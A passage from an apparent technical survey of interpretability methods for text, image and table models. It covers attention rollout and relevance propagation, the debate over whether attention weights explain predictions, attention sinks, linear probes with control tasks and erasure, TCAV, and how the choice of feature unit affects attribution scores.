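Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, *attention rollout*, traces the weights back to the input. It first averages the weights of the heads in each layer. It also accounts for the *residual connection*, which adds a token's old representation to attention's output. Rollout assumes that the two contribute equally, so it replaces each layer's averaged weight matrix W with 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the result as a sum over paths, where each path's value is the product of the weights along it.

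Take two tokens and two layers. In layer 1, token 1 puts 0.8 of its attention on token 2, and token 2 puts 0.4 on itself. In layer 2, token 1 puts 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on token 2. After the adjustment for the residual connection, token 1 takes 0.4 from token 2 in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 2, while keeping 0.95 of its own representation in layer 2. Token 2 keeps 0.7 of its own in layer 1. The share of the original token 2 in token 1's final representation is then

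0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.415

The last layer's weight alone would have suggested 0.1. Most of token 2's information had reached token 1 a layer earlier.

In the verb model, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the replacement test from 0.29 to 0.71. A second method, *attention flow*, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each word. Its correlation was 0.70, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. The improvement was much smaller on a ready-made sentiment model, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the last layer with gradients instead of the replacement test. The correlations there were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

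Rollout still ignores the value vectors, so in the two-token example it would favour the token that contributes nothing to the output. It also produces the same map whichever class the user asks about.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the map depend on the class by using gradients. Their simpler version, from *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), works as follows:

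1. Choose a class and compute the derivative of its score S with respect to every attention weight.
2. Multiply each derivative by the weight itself and set negative products to zero.
3. Average over the heads to get one matrix Ā per layer.
4. Start with R = I and, from the first layer to the last, replace R with R + ĀR.
5. Read off the summary token's row of R.

In the two-token head, the output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10. Its derivative is 0 with respect to token 1's weight and 10 with respect to token 2's. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding derivative gives 0.9 × 0 = 0 and 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same result as zeroing the value vectors.

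Setting negative products to zero can give a positive score to a token that has no net effect. If one head uses a token as evidence for the class (+1) and another uses it equally strongly as evidence against (−1), the two cancel, but the method averages 1 and 0 and gives the token 0.5.

The 2020 version multiplies the derivatives by relevance scores passed back from the output, rather than by the attention weights. Chefer and colleagues tested it on the Vision Transformer by masking the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.0, rollout 20.1 and raw last-layer attention 24.0. Applied to the last layer alone, their method scored 18.0, so most of its improvement over raw attention came from the derivatives and relevance scores rather than from following attention through the layers.

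The text test compared the highlighted words with passages that people had marked in film reviews, and the paper's method again did best. The two successes are evidence of different things, because the text test measures plausibility while the masking test for images measures the effect on the model.

### AttnLRP

Relevance propagation, in full *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), follows a conservation principle, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains: the contributions in every layer add up to the output score. In a linear layer, each input xᵢ receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to each output j:

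Rᵢ = the sum over j of [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (x₁w₁ⱼ + x₂w₂ⱼ + …)] × Rⱼ

Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the weights and the value vectors. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduced a version, now known as CP-LRP, that treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the value vectors. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that this ignores how the model chose the weights. Their method has three steps for each head:

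1. Split the relevance of each product Aᵢⱼvⱼ equally between the weight and the value vector.
2. Pass the weights' half back through the softmax. The score zᵢⱼ receives zᵢⱼ × (R(Aᵢⱼ) − Aᵢⱼ × the total relevance of token i's weights).
3. Split the relevance of each score equally between the query and the key.

In the two-token head, the whole output comes from the product 0.1 × 10. CP-LRP assigns a relevance of 1 to token 2's value vector and none to token 1. AttnLRP assigns 0.5 to token 2's value vector and 0.5 to token 2's attention weight. If the scores were 2.2 and 0, AttnLRP's softmax step would assign a relevance of 2.2 × (0 − 0.9 × 0.5) = −0.99 to token 1's score and 0 to token 2's score. The negative sign is reasonable because token 1's score reduces token 2's attention weight, and deleting token 1 raised the output.

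But scores of 0 and −2.2 produce the same weights. Token 1's score then receives a relevance of 0, and token 2's receives −2.2 × (0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5) = −0.99. The negative relevance has moved from token 1 to token 2, although the head's output is unchanged.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equal split has a related fault. Multiplying 2 × 3 × 4 gives 24 in any order, but the rule assigns relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, and 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). In the paper's experiment, two small networks for handwritten digits that differed only in the order of multiplication produced AttnLRP maps with a correlation of just 0.79.

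They then compared methods on BERT models that classify film reviews, using short sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They measured how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out scores. They also ran a removal test, which measured how much less the model's output deteriorates when the lowest-ranked words are removed first than when the highest-ranked words are.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: removal test | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal test |
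|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Rollout does badly on both measures. On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP does slightly better in the removal test. Leave-one-out does worse than either in the removal test, so it is a doubtful standard for judging them. AttnLRP is also faster than leave-one-out. Achtibat and colleagues report that it takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

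### The dispute over attention in text models

The best-known debate about whether attention explains a model's predictions took place in 2019 and concerned an older kind of network. A recurrent network, usually a *BiLSTM*, processed the text in both directions and produced one hidden representation per word. A single attention layer then averaged these representations, and a classifier took the average as input.

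Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Attention weights agreed weakly with gradients. Their rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was about 0.4 on SST and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. Replacing the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately raised the correlations to 0.69 and 0.65. This suggests that the agreement was weak largely because the recurrent network mixes words before the attention layer.

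"Attention is not Explanation" also tested changes to the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output, even where one word had held most of the attention. The paper also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and often found some. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", but its output was 0.01 both with those weights and with weights that favoured "was".

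Diabetes was an exception. When the model inferred from hospital notes that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth about a model, and that a large number of irrelevant words could lower a rank correlation.

Serrano and Smith used an easier test, which checked only whether attention weights rank the representations entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those representations relate to the original words. In their recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the most-attended sentence usually didn't change the decision. In 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removing that sentence nor removing a random one changed it.

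The next experiment removed items from the top of a ranking until the model's decision changed. For every model that mixed words before the attention layer, ranking by the gradient with respect to the attention weights needed fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without such mixing, ranking by attention weights did about as well as ranking by gradients, or better.

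Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a network learns its attention layer together with its other layers, so weights inserted by hand for one review don't belong to any trained model. They also held that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

Their simplest check was to train the same network with all the weights fixed to be equal. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall:

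| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Attention hardly helps on the last two tasks, so changing the weights hardly matters, as expected. Wiegreffe and Pinter remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both tasks from their later tests.

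Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. The networks did so, but their attention weights could not be made as different from the originals as those Jain and Wallace found by searching separately for each review. To test whether the alternative weights were as useful as the originals, Wiegreffe and Pinter put each set into a simple network that processes each word separately. On IMDB, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 with weights it had learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones.

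This last result shows that learned attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but not that the original network relied on those words, which faithfulness requires. Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that very different attention weights can accompany the same predictions, so their evidence supports using attention as a clue to a decision but not as the only correct explanation of it.

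A follow-up, *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), helps explain why the weights could change with so little effect on the outputs. It modified the recurrent networks to make the hidden representations of different words less alike, and shuffling the weights then changed the outputs significantly. If the representations of "waste" and "was" are nearly identical, the weighted average stays about the same whichever word gets more weight.

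The experiments don't transfer directly to transformers, which have many attention layers and heads, although the problem of mixing does carry over.

### Attention sinks in language models

Large language models put much of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named such tokens *attention sinks* and found that the effect persisted when the opening tokens were replaced with line breaks. One explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they prevent the layers from mixing information between tokens too much.

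A sink distorts an attention map whether or not the map includes it. Suppose the sink takes 0.8 of a head's attention weight. Including it makes all the other words look unimportant. If the map leaves it out and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, each becomes five times larger, and a head that was contributing almost nothing appears to attend strongly to particular words.

Early tokens have another advantage in these models because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. If every token in a ten-token text spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the first token receives an average weight of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10 ≈ 0.29 and the last receives 0.01. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this bias carries over to rollout and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

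Similar distortions occur in models that process images and text together. Chen, Tan and Shen (2026) found in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* that tokens marking the boundary of an image can place high attention on unrelated areas.

### Background patches that store information about the whole image

An attention map for an image usually shows how much the summary token attends to each patch. As with Grad-CAM, software enlarges the grid of values to cover the image. A user can also pick a patch and display its weights, which show where that patch takes information from, not what the classifier used.

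In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues investigated bright spots in attention maps on empty background such as sky. In large models, about 2% of the tokens had representation vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These tokens came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours. Probes recovered less information about the patch from these tokens than from others, but more about the whole image. The models had apparently learned to reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

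High attention to a patch of sky may therefore reflect information about a dog in the foreground. Darcet and colleagues added a few tokens, called *registers*, that correspond to no part of the image. Models trained with registers no longer stored information in background patches, and their attention maps became smoother.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long representations to a small set of neurons. They got much the same effect in existing models, without retraining, by shifting those neurons' activity to an extra token.

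Sinks and storage patches look alike on an attention map, but they can differ in content. BERT's separator token contributes little because its value vectors are short, whereas a storage patch can hold much of the model's information about the image. So ignoring the highlighted token would be fairly safe for BERT but could be a mistake for an image model.

### Columns and rows in tables

Table models can apply attention between the columns of one row or between different rows. TabNet (Arik and Pfister, 2019) uses attention to select columns. It processes a row in several steps, and at each step it multiplies the columns by weights that sum to 1. A variant of the softmax allows weights of exactly 0, so a column can drop out of a step. TabNet's weights are easier to interpret than those of a deep transformer layer because they apply to the original columns. However, a column with a weight of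 0 can still influence the prediction by affecting which other columns get weight.

The FT-Transformer also attends to columns, but it does so through several layers, so the weights in later layers apply to mixtures of information from several columns. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* ranks the columns by averaging the summary token's attention weights over all heads, layers and rows. This gives one ranking for the whole dataset and doesn't explain individual predictions.

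Attention between rows instead shows which labelled examples the model draws on for a new case. The attention-weighted vote that reproduced most of TabPFNv2's accuracy takes its weights from layer 9. Biloš and colleagues found that attention between rows suddenly becomes sharp in this layer, with the largest weight averaging 0.925. If, for a new loan applicant, the model gives weights of 0.7 and 0.1 to two past applicants who defaulted and 0.2 to one who repaid, a weighted vote puts the probability of default at 0.8.

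Across the 49 datasets, such votes had an average correlation of 0.89 with TabPFNv2's own probabilities. The correlation was highest with two classes (0.93) and lowest with ten (0.80). When Biloš and colleagues made the layer-9 weights equal, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the same as always guessing the most common class. The model therefore depends on this attention pattern, although later layers also contribute when there are many classes.

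The vote only approximates the model. Biloš and colleagues call a rule faithful only if its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's and it meets several other conditions. TabPFNv2's vote met all the conditions on 40 of the 49 datasets.

The vote loses 39.5 points on TabICLv2, and none of this model's layers has sharp attention. A different rule averages the final representations of the labelled rows in each class, then assigns the new row to the class with the nearest average. This rule comes within about 1 point of TabICLv2's accuracy but loses 33 points on TabPFNv2.

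Nevertheless, making the attention weights equal in all twelve blocks of TabICLv2's main transformer lowers accuracy by 29 points. Attention can therefore be essential to a model even when the weights do not identify the examples behind a prediction.

A difference between the tests could account for much of why attention appears to matter far more in these table results than in text. In text, equal weights lowered F1 by at most 7 points, but Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their networks with equal weights from the start, so the other layers could adapt. Biloš and colleagues imposed equal weights on a finished model.

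A large attention weight may be on a word, an image patch, a table column or a labelled example. In the loan case, a large column weight may be on income, while a large row weight may be on one past applicant. The row weight doesn't show whether the two applicants are alike in income, age or something else. The closest equivalent to a row weight in text is attention to a worked example in a prompt, rather than to a word in a film review.

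## What does a probe show in text, image and table models?

A researcher has to train a probe separately, whereas the network computes its own attention weights. The probe's accuracy therefore depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the network, and those choices differ between text, images and tables.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method for image classifiers. For the hidden representation hₖ at layer k, their probe is

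fₖ(hₖ) = softmax(Whₖ + b)

where the matrix W and the vector b are the probe's own parameters. The output is one probability per class. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class. The network's own parameters stay fixed. This training problem has no false minima in which a probe could get stuck, so the result doesn't depend on where training starts. The score is the accuracy, or the error rate, on inputs that the probe has not seen.

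A probe's labels can be the network's own classes or any other property. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the score depends on the network, its training data, the type of probe and the probe's dataset.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and Alain and Bengio probed its layers for those classes. The probe's error rate was 0.94 after the first block of layers, 0.77 after the eighth, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. Some of this drop may come from the probe's input getting larger. A layer can contain millions of numbers, too many for a practical probe, so Alain and Bengio averaged each feature map over the whole image, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But the probe had 1,024 numbers at every block from the eighth to the thirteenth, and its error still fell,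 so a larger input can't explain the whole drop.

A later layer can't contain more information about the photograph than an earlier one, because the network computes the later layer from the earlier one. Probes do better on later layers because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use. Similarly, a printout of an image file's bytes contains all the information in the picture, but nobody could recognize a lion by reading it.

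Even an untrained network can make information easier for a probe to use. On handwritten digits, a probe of the raw pixels had an error rate of 8%. When Alain and Bengio passed the pixels through layers with random parameters, the error fell to 2%. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything about the property in training.

### Control tasks for text

In text models, researchers often probe each token's representation for a linguistic property such as its part of speech. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise the word "table" could memorise that it is a noun. It would then score well even if the representation contained nothing about grammar.

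Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. The tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe can only learn them by heart. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model:

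| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on real grammar, but it memorises far more. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with 1,000 hidden units scored slightly higher on random answers (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

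Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

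Control accuracy depends on the network as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found that a linear probe of the language model GPT-2 scored 48.8% on a control task. After they reset GPT-2's parameters to random values, the same kind of probe scored 35.8%. Control accuracy thus also reflects how easily a probe can tell words apart in the representation, so keeping words distinct lowers a network's selectivity.

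The two controls can give contradictory results. Li and colleagues' own method places 200 trained vectors before the sentence so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label, without a separate classifier. Its selectivity is 19.8, against 40.8 for the linear probe, so it appears to memorise more. But with the random version of GPT-2, it gets only 13.1% of parts of speech right, barely more than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%). The linear probe gets 38.8%, so by that measure Li and colleagues' method learns much less on its own.

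Selectivity seems most reliable for comparing ordinary probes of the same layer, as in the table above, and less so for comparing layers or networks. It is also hard to apply to other modalities. Even for text, Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. Image patches rarely repeat exactly, so they can't be given a random label by type, as words are. Categories in a table do repeat, but a numeric value such as an income of 41,250 euros may occur only once.

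### Erasing or editing what a probe finds

In the two-token example, a probe perfectly recovered a coordinate that had no effect on the output. Belinkov describes an experiment that shows the same problem in trained networks. The researchers trained networks on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from those networks.

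To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers often delete the direction that the probe found. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, they replace each representation h with

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

and run the rest of the network. They take a large fall in the network's accuracy as evidence that it uses the property, and no fall as evidence that it doesn't.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting the part of a representation that a probe uses usually leaves the property in place. Suppose a representation stores a label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate just as well. The network's accuracy collapses if it uses the first coordinate and doesn't change if it uses the second. Since y is still there in both cases, the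 experiment can't show how the network would perform without it.

Jiang trained small networks of five types on three tasks, including tracking whether a string had contained an odd number of 1s so far (parity) and tracking how deeply brackets were nested. When Jiang deleted one direction and refitted the probe, it came within 0.02 of its original score in 58 of 60 runs.

A more thorough method, *iterative nullspace projection*, is to delete the probe's direction, refit the probe, delete the new direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. Earlier researchers had developed this method and used it to check whether a network needs a property, a test they called *amnesic probing*. Jiang compared the resulting damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions, because removing most of a layer could harm a network whatever the directions contained.

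On parity and a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random directions removed at most 4% in those nine. In seven of the ten combinations, some runs reached the limit of 100 directions while a probe could still beat chance, so the erasure was incomplete in those runs. Even so, the difference between deleting the probe's directions and deleting random ones is strong evidence that the networks used the information the probes read.

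One parity run had the opposite result. After 23 deletions, a new linear probe for parity at that layer scored 0.514, close to chance (0.5), but the network lost no accuracy. The network may have used a nonlinear form of the same information, which this kind of erasure doesn't remove.

The layer with the most accurate probe may not be the one where deleting the probe's direction lowers the model's accuracy most. Jiang also trained a larger pretrained model, Mamba-130M, on the bracket task. The probe did best at layer 23, with an accuracy of 99.0%, but deleting its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The largest drop, averaging 46 points, was at layer 19.

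Researchers can also edit a representation and check whether the output changes as expected. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this with language models that often answer better after writing out their reasoning. They copied the representation of one token from the written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They repeated this for many tokens and trained a linear probe to predict from the copied representation whether the answer would be correct.

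The probe's average AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B was 0.84 over 25 tasks. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on questions outside its training data, so it could not score well by memorising questions. Because the labels come from an intervention, this probe, unlike one for parts of speech, detects something about a representation's effect on the answer.

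Mehrafarin and Konstas then computed a direction for each question by subtracting half the average of its unsuccessful representations from the average of its successful ones. Turning the model's last representation of the prompt to that direction raised accuracy without written reasoning from 46% to 85%. Building the direction requires knowing the correct answer, so the result is evidence about the representations but not yet a way to answer new questions. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. The probe had found a difference that held across questions, but the averaged direction was not enough to correct the answers.

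### Linear probing and concept vectors for images

Image researchers usually use "linear probing" to find out which pretrained network provides the most useful features for a new task, such as recognising bird species. They freeze each network, train a linear classifier on its final representations, and compare the classifiers' accuracy. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the network itself uses the distinction between two species. Darcet and colleagues used probes more as text researchers usually do, and found information about the whole image in background patches.

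*Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, comes closer to explaining predictions because it combines a probe with a gradient. It works as follows for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra":

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their representations at one layer. Its weight vector v, pointing towards the striped side, is the *concept activation vector*.
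3. For each photograph of a zebra, compute the gradient ∇S of the zebra score with respect to the representation at that layer.
4. Multiply the gradient by v to find how the score would change with a small step in the direction of "striped".

The result is the share of photographs for which the score would rise:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with ∇S · v > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

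A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of the photographs. A tiny rise counts as much as a large one. A meaningless direction can also get a high score by chance, so users repeat the procedure with different random photographs and compare the results with those for random concepts.

TCAV also relies on v pointing from "not striped" to "striped". A classifier's weights may not point that way, as Mehrafarin and Konstas note about their own probes. Suppose the first coordinate of a representation is stripes plus brightness, the second is brightness alone, and the striped and unstriped photographs are equally bright on average. The best classifier for stripes subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so v is proportional to (1, −1).

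Suppose the zebra score is the second coordinate. Adding stripes changes only the first coordinate, so it has no effect on the score. But the score's gradient is (0, 1), and its dot product with v is negative for every photograph, so TCAV is 0, which wrongly indicates that stripes count against "zebra". The difference between the two sets' average representations is proportional to (1, 0), so its dot product with the gradient is 0, which matches the absence of any effect.

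A saliency map could highlight a zebra's flank without showing whether its stripes, colour or outline mattered. TCAV can test whether the stripes mattered, but only if someone thinks to test them and collects examples of stripes.

### Probing tabular foundation models

Gradient-boosted trees have no hidden layers to probe, because the model only adds up the numbers at the trees' leaves. Neural table models have hidden representations, and recent research has concentrated on tabular foundation models, where a row's representation can depend on the rest of the table as well as on its own values.

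Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, gave TabPFN v2 synthetic tables that followed the rule z = αx + βy and tried to read the coefficients α and β with a probe. They first made a separate table for each pair of coefficients and fitted the model to each one separately. A probe trained on the representations pooled from these fits did badly, even on its training data. They then merged the data into one table, with an extra column identifying each row's pair of coefficients. Within this single fit, probes could recover the coefficients, improving sharply at layer 6 and getting worse at the last layer.

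Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model encodes coefficients differently in each fit. They also caution that the successful probe probably identifies which group a row belongs to. If every row in group 7 has α = 2.5, identifying the group is enough to predict α. The probe didn't receive the extra column's token, but attention could have carried that column's content into the other tokens. A control task could test this explanation by assigning each group an arbitrary number and training a probe to predict that number.

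The failure with separate fits is not conclusive either, because that experiment gave the probe only one example per table. Gupta and colleagues joined the representations of all the rows in a table into one long input, whereas each row of the merged table was its own example.

The objection about groups applies less to another of their experiments, which used the rule z = a·b + c. A linear probe could read the product a·b in the middle layers, and the product then became harder to read as the final answer formed. Since a·b differs from row to row, the probe couldn't get it by recognising a group.

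Biloš and colleagues avoided pooling by training new probes for each table and layer. In TabPFNv2, the probes' average accuracy for class labels over 49 datasets rose from 0.467 at layer 8 to 0.780 at layer 9, the same layer where attention between rows becomes sharp. Always guessing the most common class would give about 0.50. At the last layer, the probes' accuracy fell to 0.602, although the model's accuracy is 0.854. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the model later uses.

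A different kind of readout could recover the classes from much earlier layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) trained a separate copy of the model's output component, or *decoder*, for each layer of six table models. These decoders predicted well from early layers in all six, including TabPFNv2.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The decoders are larger than linear probes and learned from many synthetic tables, whereas each probe learned from a single real table. Biloš and colleagues trained their probes on labelled rows. Rezaei Balef and colleagues instead read the representations of new rows, because those of labelled rows already contain label information. One kind of probe begins to succeed at layer 9, but the information may first appear well before that. The decoders also worked on tables outside their training data, so the model seems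 to represent its predictions in a format shared across tables, even if it doesn't represent coefficients that way.

Biloš and colleagues also removed parts of the network and compared two probes. A frozen probe keeps the parameters it learned from the intact network, while a retrained probe is fitted again to the altered one. Removing one component of block 0, the first block of TabPFNv2, cut the frozen probe's accuracy at layer 9 by 37.6 points, to 0.404. They report that a retrained probe still beat chance, and conclude that the class information survived in a form the rest of the network couldn't use. The evidence for that is weak, because the retrained probe also lost about 40 points.

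The contrast is clearer for block 9. When it was removed, the frozen probe lost 32.9 points, but a retrained probe lost only 6.3 on the 11 datasets where Biloš and colleagues tried retraining. After the block that compresses each row was removed from TabICLv2, the retrained probe described earlier still recovered most of the class labels, but a frozen probe lost 26 points and fell to 0.555. Like the frozen probe, the later layers can't adapt to the damage, so the frozen probe is the better guide to what they can still use.

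### Correcting probe accuracy for chance

Probe accuracies all lie between 0 and 1, but guessing earns more on some tasks than on others. A common correction is

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. An accuracy of 75% on two equally common classes becomes (0.75 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.50. An accuracy of 60% on seventeen equally common classes becomes (0.60 − 0.059)/0.941 = 0.575. The probe with the lower accuracy has the better corrected score.

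If some classes are more common than others, always guessing the most common one is a stricter baseline than guessing at random. The table compares linear probes from each modality with this baseline. *Coreference* is the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

| Probe | Accuracy | Most common class | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last block: 1,000 image classes | 0.69 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
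| GPT-2, last layer: part of speech | 0.896 | 0.126 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2, last layer: coreference | 0.812 | 0.783 | 0.13 |
| TabPFNv2, layer 9: class labels (average of 49 datasets) | 0.780 | about 0.50 | about 0.56 |

The coreference probe has the second-highest accuracy but by far the lowest corrected score. If the baseline were random guessing between two answers, its corrected score would be 0.62. The table probe has higher accuracy than the image probe but a lower corrected score.

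Corrected scores still measure different things. ResNet-50's probe predicts the classes that the network learned in training, GPT-2's predicts grammatical labels that were not part of its training, and TabPFNv2's predicts labels from the table given as input. Using an untrained network as the baseline would also change which accuracy scores 0. A linear probe of the random GPT-2 already gets 38.8% of parts of speech right, so the trained model's corrected score would fall from 0.88 to 0.83. On handwritten digits, an accuracy of 98% would score 0, because a probe on random layers already reaches it.

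Some researchers report probe results as AUROC or R² instead of accuracy. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment with LLaMA, 17% of the copied representations led to a correct answer. A probe that always predicted failure would have an accuracy of 83% but an AUROC of 0.5, so their probe's AUROC of 0.84 is a much better result than an accuracy of 84% would be. Gupta and colleagues measure R², which is 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average coefficient.

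## What counts as one feature, and what does removing it mean?

A probe's score depends on its labels and on what counts as chance. An attribution depends instead on which unit of the input gets a score and what replaces that unit when a method removes it. Researchers usually make both of these choices differently for images, text and tables.

### Pixels, patches, tokens and columns

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which a Vision Transformer groups into 196 patches. A film review has tens or hundreds of tokens, and a table row may have twenty named columns.

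The number of features affects the size of the attributions. Suppose a model's output is 0.9 for the actual input and 0 for the baseline input, and the attributions add up to the difference:

| Unit | Number of features | Average attribution | Features in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour value | 150,528 | 0.000006 | 7,526 |
| Image patch | 196 | 0.0046 | 10 |
| Token of a 200-token review | 200 | 0.0045 | 10 |
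| Table column | 20 | 0.045 | 1 |

An attribution of 0.04 would be slightly below average for a column but almost nine times the average for a patch.

The top 5% of a table row is a single named column, such as "income", while the top 5% of a photograph is thousands of pixel values that mean nothing individually, so people have to judge them by the shapes they form. Text tokens fall in between because a whole word usually makes sense alone, but a piece of a word may not.

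Adding up the scores of small units doesn't generally give the score of a larger one. Suppose a model outputs 1 for "dog" if it finds both an ear and a nose, and 0 otherwise, and either of two neighbouring pixels is enough to show the nose. If the ear and the two pixels are three separate features, the ear's Shapley value is 2/3, because adding the ear raises the output from 0 to 1 unless it is added first. Each nose pixel gets 1/6, so the nose gets 1/3 in total. If the two pixels form one patch instead, the ear and the nose get 1/2 each. The difference is larger with leave-one-out, because removing either nose pixel alone changes nothing, while removing the patch lowers the output by 1.

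When scattered pixels are removed from an image, their neighbours still carry most of the information, so Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) propose removing whole squares in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Less is More* that units can also be too large to locate what matters. Tables have a similar problem, because a category with ten possible values often enters a model as ten yes-or-no columns, which the user can count as one feature or as ten.

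### What takes a feature's place

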